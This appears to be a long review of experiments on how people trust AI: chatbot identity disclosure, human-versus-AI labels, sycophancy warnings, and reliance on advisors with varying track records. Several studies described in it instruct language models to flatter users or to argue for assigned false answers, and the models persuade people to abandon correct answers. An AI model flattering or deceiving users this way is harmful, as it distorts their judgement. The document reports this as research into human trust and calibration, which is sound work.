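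The safer conclusion is that one word in a greeting is a weak disclosure, not that disclosure does nothing. One in seven people still believed they had talked to a human after the bot had said otherwise. If three quarters of users miss the disclosure, even a strong reaction among the rest will barely change the average. The test also covered three answers at once (human, non-human and "I do not know"). Comparing only the two shares who answered "human" gives a p-value of about 0.03, but this overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data.

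Users who do notice a disclosure can react to it even when it tells them nothing new. De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, ran three experiments, with 160, 231 and 214 participants, in which people ordered a meal from a working chatbot. The bot followed fixed rules, offered buttons to press and took every order without a mistake. At least 95% of the people in each disclosure group reported noticing the disclosure. The researchers measured trust in the delivery company on a scale from 1 to 7:

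| Version of the chat | Trust without disclosure | Trust with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "I am a chatbot" in the greeting | 5.26 | 4.81 |
| Second experiment: plain style | 5.35 | 4.23 |
| Second experiment: sociable style | 5.03 | 5.23 |
| Third experiment: notice before the chat | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Third experiment: reminders during the chat | 5.26 | 3.82 |

The fall in trust disappeared when the sociable bot used emojis, animated pictures, informal language and the customer's name, though none of these made the orders more accurate. As in Yan's group chats, a friendly manner mattered at least as much as identity.

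The researchers believe that disclosure mid-chat activates "speciesism", a conviction that humans are superior to other entities, including machines. In the third experiment, trust fell only among people who scored high on it. However, their scale also includes items on whether people prefer dealing with humans and can't stand being served by non-human agents. People who dislike chatbots would naturally react worse to reminders that they were using one. The reminders were also clumsy, such as "I am a programmed textbot", so part of the large fall may be a reaction to the wording.

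In the sales calls, disclosure did harm when it came at the start, but here a notice before the food order did none. The customers on the phone had not asked for the call and could end it, whereas the participants had agreed to place an order and did so. Intentions to buy were also less sensitive to disclosure than trust was. They hardly changed in the first experiment (5.17 without disclosure and 5.06 with it) and fell clearly only with the repeated reminders, from 5.32 to 3.94.

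De Cicco and colleagues stress that trust fell even though the disclosed and undisclosed bots performed identically and without error. They say the disclosure reminded people of something they already knew. If so, it carried almost no information about reliability, and a fall of a whole point is hard to justify as a judgement of accuracy. But the question was whether the company keeps its promises and looks after its customers. The company was invented, as more than 90% of participants in the first two experiments realised, so it had no record against which to check their trust.

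### A partner whose conduct is on record

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) avoided several of these problems by having people play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns most by defecting while the other cooperates. Cooperating therefore means relying on the partner to do the same. The game ran for at least 50 rounds, so players repeatedly saw whether their reliance was justified, and the researchers recorded each partner's choices.

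The experiment varied actual and perceived identity separately. Of the 698 players, 350 had a human partner and 348 had a bot, which used an algorithm that learns from the other player's moves. About half of each group received the truth about their partner and the rest received a false description:

| | Described as human | Described as a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 170 players | 180 players |
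| Bot partner | 160 players | 188 players |

On average, people cooperated in 46% of their moves when their partner was actually a bot and 41% when it was actually a human, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the game while the bots kept theirs steady. But players cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. Bots therefore did better than real humans when they passed as human, but lost that whole advantage when players knew they were bots.

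Whether this was a mistake depends on how the partners behaved. In the first round, when players knew only how their partner had been described, the description made no significant difference. In the second and third rounds, they cooperated less with supposed bots than with supposed humans who had been equally cooperative. The commercial experiments cannot show whether people give the same conduct less credit when it seems to come from a machine, because they have no comparable record of how trustworthy the seller or company was.

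The gap also lasted all 50 rounds, even though players constantly got feedback on outcomes. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot as if it were human, but this changed nothing. The distrust probably cost players money, since those who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58).

The persistence of players' suspicion is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because the bots adapted too. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of its expected earnings. When its partner defects, the estimate falls, and the bot becomes less likely to aim for mutual cooperation. Bots that players knew to be bots met more defection, which lowered their estimates. After enough rounds, a player's initially excessive suspicion may have become partly justified. A support bot that answers everyone alike would not change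 in this way, so feedback might correct customers' trust more easily.

Defection also doesn't prove distrust. A player may defect even while expecting the bot to cooperate, because cheating a machine hurts nobody. People break promises to computers more readily than promises to humans, according to the study. To separate low expectations of the bot from low regard for it, the researchers would have had to ask players what they expected their partner to do next.

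### Has the effect shrunk?

The bots in these experiments were primitive by current standards. Sara sometimes asked people to rephrase a simple complaint, and the pizza bot worked mostly through buttons. A customer in 2019 had some reason to expect trouble from a bot on the phone. If the disclosure effect reflected such expectations, it should have shrunk as bots improved and customers noticed, but better bots would not necessarily reduce an effect that came from prejudice or a weaker sense of obligation.

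A newer field experiment found a much smaller effect than the sales-call experiment. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform to calls from a voice chatbot that acted as a dispatcher. When the bot disclosed its identity, drivers' response rate fell by about 11%. This doesn't show that attitudes softened between the two experiments. The manuscript dates from 2022, so the bot belongs to an earlier generation. The settings also differ, since a driver who responds to a dispatcher about freight is looking for work, while the financial company's customers were deciding whether to spend money.

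One study of a language model found that disclosure had the opposite effect. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, an undated working paper, combines a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment. Without disclosure, advertising copy that ChatGPT wrote or helped write did at least as well as copy written by humans alone, and disclosing ChatGPT's role improved consumers' response. But people reading an advertisement know that someone wants to sell them something, whoever wrote it, and they aren't talking to anyone who could turn out to be a machine.

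It is therefore unclear whether the large penalty in the sales calls has shrunk. A direct test would have a current language model make the same kind of call, with disclosure at the same points, and would add a group of customers who learn they are talking to a person. It would also need to follow the customers long enough to find out whether the offer was worth accepting.

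## The same answer labelled as human or AI

Most of the sales and service experiments recorded how customers reacted to a bot but not whether its offer or answer was good. Quality is easier to study with written advice, because researchers can check an answer beforehand and then show the same words under different labels. In many experiments of this kind, people rate an answer somewhat higher when they think a human wrote it. Far fewer test whether a label helps people tell good answers from bad ones, and in the most informative of them, the human label made people much worse at it.

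### What a fixed text can show

If an experiment gives every group the same answer but leaves it unlabelled for one group, researchers can tell whether the human label raises trust or the AI label lowers it.

Measuring resolution requires both good and bad answers. Suppose readers give good answers labelled as human an average trust rating of 4.2 out of 5 and bad ones 3.8, a gap of 0.4. The AI label might lower both ratings by 0.5, which would make readers more suspicious but no better at telling the answers apart. Or it might leave the good answers at 4.2 and lower the bad ones to 3.0, tripling the gap to 1.2. An experiment with only good answers would miss this improvement.

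Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, studied 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a news headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Participants seem to have assumed that the label meant AI had done all the work, but they did not take it to mean that the headline was false.

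Fixed-text experiments also leave out one of the main ways a label could help, which is to identify answers from the more reliable source. When researchers assign labels at random, the label doesn't predict quality, so it can improve or worsen resolution only by changing how people read the text, for example by making them more careful. These experiments therefore can't show how much a truthful label would help customers who know how reliable each source is.

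### Medical advice

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short exchanges in which someone asked a digital health service about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. The label attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers, and a doctor had edited and checked them.

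In the first experiment, people rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable under the doctor label than under the AI label. This difference is small, since a randomly chosen person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than one from the AI group about 58% of the time. Empathy ratings differed by almost the same amount (0.27), while the label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand. The second experiment, with a sample representative of the British population, showed the same pattern. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice when AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

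A doctor's revision did not reduce the penalty, since advice from a chatbot and a doctor together scored no higher than advice from a chatbot alone. This is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, because a doctor revising a chatbot's answers should catch some of its mistakes. Participants may have suspected that the doctor would approve whatever the chatbot wrote, but the researchers did not ask.

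The labels made no statistically significant difference to the only behaviour measured, which was whether participants saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. At the end of the second experiment, 19.3% of the doctor group did so, compared with 18.5% of the AI group and 22.9% of the group with both. But saving a link is a sign of curiosity more than of trust, since people who doubt a chatbot may still want to try it.

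All the advice in these experiments was medically sound, so trusting it less made participants' judgments less accurate. Their caution may still have been reasonable, because readers who can't check medical facts have to rely partly on their beliefs about doctors and chatbots. The experiments can't show whether the same caution would have protected participants from bad advice.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, did include bad advice. They took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online health service where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers and no labels:

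| Source of the answer | Trust (1 to 5) | Judged valid | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, and trusted the inaccurate ones about as much as the doctors'. They rated accurate AI answers 0.20 points higher than inaccurate ones, a small gap compared with how much individual ratings varied. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 56% of the time. That is slightly worse than the 60% that Steyvers and colleagues found for general questions, and well below what a patient would need.

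The title's claim that people trust AI medical answers too much is less well supported. The researchers classed an answer as low accuracy when most of the four physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also seem to have been influenced by labels. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, knowing which answers came from the AI, and scored the AI's as clearly less accurate. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference.

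If those six were right, participants had no reason to trust the doctors more. They also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which was a reason to trust them less. The examples in Shekar and colleagues' paper include typos and garbled sentences, as one might expect from busy people answering strangers online.

In a further experiment, 100 people read the same kinds of answer under one of three labels: "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by A.I." The labels mostly made little difference. But people trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more under the doctor label than under either of the others, while the label did not significantly affect trust in the inaccurate ones (p = 0.49). Taken at face value, the doctor label improved resolution, because it raised trust only in accurate answers. However, each label had only about 33 readers, and Shekar and colleagues don't report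 a direct test of whether the label affected trust in accurate answers more than in inaccurate ones. Without that test, a significant effect for accurate answers and a non-significant one for inaccurate answers do not establish that the two effects differ.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) also found that source and label can have opposite effects on trust in health information. In their survey of 142 people, which varied the two separately, participants trusted text from a language model more than text from health professionals, but they trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. A company seeking the highest trust ratings would therefore have an incentive to present AI-written answers as a person's work.

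In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse rather than an AI, but this mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. Whether advice seems intuitive is a poor guide to its accuracy in medicine, where good advice can be surprising.

### Sound and unsound arguments

Readers often have to take medical facts on trust, but they can check an argument themselves. The more they can learn from the text about whether an answer is correct, the less the label should matter. Suppose a reader believes that doctors are right 90% of the time and chatbots 80%, or odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the text reveals nothing about whether the answer is correct, the reader's confidence should stay at those levels. Now suppose the reader spots a flaw that is 100 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. By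 Bayes' rule, both odds shrink by a factor of 100, so confidence should fall to about 8% under the doctor label and 4% under the AI label, and the gap between the labels shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 4.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge flawed reasoning under different labels. They gave 505 Americans a brief introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to judge 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional or generalising from a few cases. For each story, some participants saw a sound comment and others saw a fallacious one.

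At the start, participants learned that all the comments came from humans, from AI, from humans with AI assistance or from AI with human assistance, while a fifth group learned nothing about the source. In reality, humans had written all of them with AI assistance. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5 and, at the end, their trust in the commenter:

| Label | Logic of sound comments | Logic of fallacious comments | Gap | Trust in the commenter |
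|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

The labels did not significantly change ratings of sound comments, but fallacious comments scored almost a point higher when labelled as human-written than when unlabelled. The gap between sound and fallacious comments, which measures resolution, was less than a third as large with the human label as with no label. Compared with no label, the AI label did not significantly change trust or the ratings of fallacious comments.

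Trust followed the same order, although the comments were equally sound under every label. Among participants who correctly recalled their label, trust averaged 3.69 for humans, 2.88 for AI and 2.71 with no label. These figures alone can't show resolution, because participants rated trust only once, after reading all 32 comments. The questionnaire also asked about the commenter's warmth and integrity, which people might reasonably judge differently in humans and machines. The ratings of logic are better evidence of an error, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who made it.

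Nahar and colleagues think the human label encouraged people to rely on a quick impression. In support of this, participants who saw either of the human-led labels finished in about 25 minutes on average, while the others took about 28. Participants who read more carefully may have noticed more flaws. Ratings of sound comments did not fall, whereas they should have if these participants had also become more critical of anything that looked careless.

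The researchers also asked people how confident they were in each judgement. Without a label, average confidence was 3.93 for sound comments and 3.82 for fallacious ones, a small but significant drop. The labelled groups showed no significant drop. Nahar and colleagues suggest that labels may make people feel surer than they should. This evidence is weak because the drop did not differ significantly between groups. The ratings also measured people's confidence in their own judgement, not in the comment.

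Three language models from 2025 gave the same comments about the same ratings whatever the label. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the three at separating sound comments from fallacious ones, but its rating gaps of 1.17 to 1.34 were smaller than the 1.47 of people who saw no label. So people could judge the arguments well, and the human label made them worse at it.

When a label named both a human and an AI, participants treated the work much like that of whichever seemed to be in charge. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had checked. This may explain why a doctor's involvement did not help in Reis and colleagues' experiments, where the doctor revised a chatbot's text. But the doctor came first in one of Shekar and colleagues' labels, and people still trusted accurate answers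 less under it than under "Doctor" alone.

When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rank the five kinds of label, 461 of the 505 put "no source disclosure" last, even though the group that saw no labels had judged best. Many described undisclosed sources as suspicious, and that suspicion may have made the unlabelled group read carefully. The researchers don't report how many of this group assumed that the comments came from AI, so it is unclear whether uncertainty about the source or a private guess explains its better judgements.

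The experiment encouraged careful reading, because participants knew they were looking for errors in reasoning and half of the comments had one. People who scroll through comments for pleasure probably do worse under any label. Each participant saw the same label on all 32 comments, so the experiment provides little evidence about websites where human and AI comments appear side by side.

### Financial advice and writing style

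Changing only the label on a text doesn't show whether people react to the way an AI writes. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied both the style and the label. For each of eight personal-finance problems, they wrote three versions of the advice with the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning. The AI-style version was neutral and analytical, the expert-style version was structured around financial principles, and the peer-style version was informal and drew on experience, like a post in an online forum. The 285 participants, all in the United States, saw the advice with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

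When the advice had no label, people rated the expert style better than the AI style on eight of ten questions, by 0.27 to 0.60 standard deviations. The largest difference was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation. Across all labels, people were also more willing to trust and rely on the expert style, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, and thought it less likely to cause financial harm.

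Some of these preferences are reasonable, because one version of the same advice can be easier to read than another. But the wording doesn't change the financial risk of following the advice. People who saw less risk when the advice was written in the expert style were judging it by its tone. A company could exploit this by having its bot write like a financial planner, without improving the advice.

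Correct labels significantly changed only the ratings of how well the advice fitted the situation, which rose by 0.40 standard deviations. Wrong labels raised ratings of AI-style advice by 0.42 standard deviations on both fit and overall quality. Kapadia and colleagues conclude that wrong labels distort judgement more than correct ones improve it. The results for overall quality support this, but correct labels raised fit ratings about as much as wrong ones did, so people may simply have liked having a label.

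Kapadia and colleagues also found that differences between styles were clearest when the advice was labelled as AI. They suggest that an AI label prompts people to look harder and an expert label encourages them to defer. Nahar and colleagues found something similar, but looking harder was less useful here because all the versions had the same substance, so greater sensitivity to style did not help readers recognise good advice. Kapadia and colleagues' comparison was also exploratory and involved few people per label.

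### Warnings about a chatbot that flatters

A label can also describe how a source behaves, which gives people a better reason to change their trust than its identity alone. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

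One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat stating that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being. Everyone talked to the same system with the same instructions, but the conversations varied from person to person, so the experiment did not strictly hold the text fixed.

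The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. We would expect this if the participants already took the chatbot for an AI, as people who chat with software in an online study probably do. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report what the unlabelled group believed, so the result can't show how people react when they learn that a supposed human is an AI.

The warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot. Trust in its moral qualities fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one, and trust in its performance fell by 0.11 with each. People also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. These changes went in the right direction, because the chatbot was not giving an honest opinion. But no group talked to a chatbot that gave balanced advice, so it is unknown whether the warnings would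 have lowered trust in such a chatbot just as much.

Neither warning reliably changed what people concluded from the conversation. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the damage. A chatbot that always takes the user's side provides no evidence about who was right, so someone who fully accepted the warning should have ignored the chatbot's approval. On average, people who saw a warning should then have been less sure that they had been right than people who saw none. Their belief that they had been right was only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant. Their willingness to repair the relationship hardly changed either.

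The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. Performance trust fell by 0.11 and self-righteousness, meaning people's belief that they were right, fell by up to 0.09, although only the fall in trust is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and the results don't rule out a fall in self-righteousness slightly larger than that. The evidence on repairing the relationship is firmer, because the longer warning had an estimated effect of −0.01 and the uncertainty around that estimate excludes an improvement as large as 0.15.

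Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. The warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and the chatbot may influence people through those feelings. People may also have thought the warning applied to more gullible users. The warning may also be hard to act on, because users learn that the advice is one-sided but don't hear the other side of the quarrel.

*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which labels also failed to reduce influence. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. It made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most people believed the label. This need not be a failure of calibration, because if the arguments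 persuaded readers, they had no reason to discount them for being written by an AI. But Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that readers are not always good at judging arguments on their merits.

### When the source is part of the value

So far, this section has treated a change in trust caused only by the label as a possible error. Emotional support is different because people who describe a painful experience may want more than well-chosen words. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied the actual and the stated source of replies to such people. AI replies generally made recipients feel more heard than human replies, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were truthful, so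 people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 people. In one study, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited a minute for a reply that they were told was being written by either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them 0.34 standard deviations more empathic when they believed a person had written them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project with 272 people and a newer model, found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

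The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also found the reply less empathic and supportive, even though nobody had suggested this. In Zhao's smaller replication, the label clearly affected how much people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but its effect on how well they felt understood was not significant.

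This pattern supports the view that a lower rating for AI is not an error here. A sentence such as "I'm so sorry, I know how much that hurts" is a claim about its author. It may be true of a stranger who has spent a minute thinking about someone else's bad week, and spending that minute is itself a small sign of care. A language model can produce the sentence without anyone spending time on it, and it is doubtful at best that there is any feeling behind it. The same words are therefore weaker evidence of care when they come from a language model. On this view, the participants who believed the human label were the ones who made a mistake, because they valued a stranger's sympathy that they had never received.

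People's choices support the same conclusion. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the preference in its title, which would be odd if people cared only about the quality of the text. Someone may prefer a clumsy note from a friend to an eloquent one from a machine without misjudging the quality of either.

The philosophical paper *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* objects that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude to the person or system offering it. A patient who distrusts psychologists may refuse therapy that would have helped, and a lonely person who dismisses a chatbot's reply because of its source may likewise lose a real benefit. People may prefer human sympathy and also underestimate how much an AI's reply would help, and ratings of empathy can't separate the preference from the underestimate.

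The defence also does not extend to factual accuracy. In the medical experiments of Reis and colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by as much as it lowered ratings of empathy. A patient may reasonably value a human doctor's concern, but whether advice about a colonoscopy is correct does not depend on whether its author cares.

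## Advice from an advisor who is not identified

In the label experiments, people were told who had supposedly written an answer but never whether it was correct. Someone who keeps returning to the same support chat often isn't told who is answering, but occasionally finds out whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their reliance to an advisor's record of right and wrong answers. The team includes Jones and Bergen, who ran the Turing test.

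### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls), and another was whether all the planets in the solar system would fit between the Earth and the moon. The researchers wanted questions that people often get wrong, and students in a trial run averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

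They then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers warned them that the advisor might not always be correct but did not say who or what it was. In the first three experiments, the advisor was always the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for in each conversation and allowed it to lie.

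Over the first four conversations, the assistant's assigned answers were always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the group. In every group the assistant agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's first answer. The main measure of reliance is the share of participants who then switched to the assistant's answer.

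### Reliance with and without feedback

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students did not. Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to get this outcome feedback or not, and dropped the assistant that was right half the time. Some of these students received only one-line hints. The table shows how many of those who had full conversations switched on the last question:

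| | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The rates are lower in Experiment 3 because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, whereas in the first two experiments it was one they had felt very unsure about. Everyone who switched in Experiment 3 therefore gave up a right answer.

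Participants relied much more on the good assistant than on the bad one when they received feedback, but about equally on both when they did not. The ten-point gap in favour of the bad assistant in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Jones and colleagues' direct tests showed that feedback changed the effect of the assistant's record, both between the first two experiments (p = 0.027) and within the third (p < 0.001).

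How much should people have relied on the assistant? Suppose a person is right with probability q and the advisor with probability r, and their errors are independent. If they disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the advisor is

r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)]

Participants' average confidence on the last question of Experiment 1 was 21. If 0 on that scale means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, this corresponds to a q of about 0.6. The formula then gives 0.86 for an advisor who is right 90% of the time, so the participant should switch. It gives 0.40 for an advisor who is right half the time, and less for a worse one, so the participant should keep their own answer. An advisor who has just been wrong four times out of four is unlikely to be right more than half the time, yet 61% of participants switched.

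The students had noticed the assistant's record. When asked how likely they were to follow each assistant's advice in a real situation, they gave the bad one 2.5 out of 7 and the good one 4.1. Feedback had changed the opinion they reported but not their reliance. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs about an AI, distinguishes this failure from cases where the opinion doesn't change or changes too little. The different failures may need different remedies. These students didn't need more feedback to learn that the assistant was bad, but many still gave in when it made a new argument on a subject they knew little about.

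In Experiment 3, some participants saw no arguments, only a line from "an experimental AI assistant" stating that one of the options was correct. Among those who received feedback, 25% followed this hint when the assistant had always been right and 6% when it had always been wrong. Conversation increased reliance on both the good and the bad assistant, but did not significantly widen the gap in reliance between them on the main measure. A customer who chats with a support bot at length may therefore come to rely on it more without getting better at judging when it is right.

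Participants were also unsure why the bad assistant kept failing. In Experiment 1, they rated honest error and deliberate misleading about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The reason affects how listeners should respond. They should ignore an advisor who makes random mistakes, but when there are only two options, an advisor who always lies is as useful as one who is always right, because listeners can choose the other answer.

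### Learning without being told the answers

During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with participants who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. Participants with the bad assistant therefore rejected about half of its false claims, but on the last question they still relied on it as much as others relied on the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

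The experiment made that conclusion unusually hard to reach. Without feedback, the obvious way for people to judge an advisor is to compare its answers with what they already know. The researchers blocked this by choosing two questions that each participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two they had answered confidently but incorrectly. However accurate the assistant was, it contradicted exactly two of the four answers. Outside the laboratory, people are presumably right more than half the time about things they feel sure of, so an advisor who keeps contradicting them probably is worse than one who doesn't.

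Earlier research on numerical advice, which Jones and colleagues discuss, did find learning without feedback. In one experiment, people estimated the dates of historical events, so an advisor who dated the signing of the American constitution to 1450 would have revealed their ignorance. An advisor choosing between two options has fewer chances to make such an obvious mistake, and one who can talk may explain it away.

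*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found signs that people learn from their own knowledge. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner, either another person or a language model, tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer. On the first question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the human partners, who were also paid to succeed. This lead shrank by about one point per question, mostly because participants became harder to mislead. Their willingness to accept true answers from Claude did not fall significantly.

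Some participants stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it. After such an experience, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human partner made no difference. Many of these questions were easy, such as who first landed on the moon, so people could catch a false claim without help. The laptop customer could similarly test the support chat with a question they can already answer, though a bot that gives the right opening hours may still be wrong about exceptions to the shop's returns policy.

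People can also learn fairly odd patterns with enough practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's stated confidence and got better over repeated trials at judging when it was correct, even when high confidence meant it was more likely to be wrong. Jones and colleagues' experiments used five short conversations in one sitting, which may have been too few to show what regular users eventually learn. However, regular users seldom get prompt feedback.

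### Trust that starts high

People deferred to the assistant from the start. Jones and colleagues had expected them to do so only after it had proved itself, and they conclude that trust in language models is "lost rather than gained." The students in Experiment 2, who had no confirmation that the assistant had ever been right, followed it about 89% of the time on the last question, almost as often as the students in Experiment 1 who had seen it get four out of four answers right.

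Trust might start so high for several reasons. The questions were difficult, the participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers had introduced their conversation partner as an advisor rather than an opponent in a debate. Most participants had probably also used chatbots before and found them good at this kind of question. If so, their trust was based on past experience, though not on anything the advisor had done in the experiment.

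When reliance is at 90%, it can fall much further than it can rise. By Bayes' rule, an error should also change people's trust more than another correct answer would.

Assistants can also earn the trust of people who start with a confident answer of their own. In Experiment 3, the good assistant persuaded 38% of people to abandon their answer when they had received no feedback, and 67% when feedback had confirmed its record. The bad assistant's rate fell from 48% without feedback to 21% with it. With about 50 people in each group, the good assistant's rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

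The 67% who followed the good assistant all got the question wrong, because it was lying to them that time. Their choice was still easy to defend given what they knew beforehand. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. If someone who is right 55% of the time disagrees with an advisor that is right 90% of the time, the formula puts the chance that the advisor is right at 0.88. The assistant's record was therefore better evidence than the participants' own near certainty.

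### When the advisor may be a person

Experiment 4 comes closest to the laptop customer's position, because participants weren't told whether their advisor was a human or a language model. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online. Of these, 263 sought advice, 123 from another participant and 140 from GPT-5. The human advisors had taken the same quiz but, like the model, were then assigned answers to argue for, so about half the time they argued against their own original answer.

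Everyone who sought advice got feedback after each question. Their advisor was right either in all of the first four conversations or in half of them. On the last question it again disagreed with them, but this time it was equally likely to be defending the truth or a falsehood. The table gives the share of participants who ended up choosing the advisor's answer:

| | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|
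| All five conversations | 83% | 65% |
| Last question, after a perfect record | 90% | 51% |
| Last question, after a half-right record | 55% | 45% |
| Last question, true claim | 78% | 65% |
| Last question, false claim | 63% | 33% |

Assignment was not entirely random. Nearly half of the people advised by a model were supposed to get a human, but no partner turned up within three minutes. Leaving these people out did not change the main results.

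When the advisor disagreed on the first question, before any advisor had a track record, 83% of people accepted the model's answer and 50% accepted the human's. After that, a good record made a large difference for the model (90% against 55%) and hardly any for humans (51% against 45%, p = 0.50). The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

People seemed to treat the same evidence differently depending on who supplied it. Those with a consistently right advisor noticed its successes even when it was human, giving humans and the model similar ratings for how often they had said something incorrect (2.8 and 2.4 out of 7). But they were much more willing to follow the model in a real situation (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for humans).

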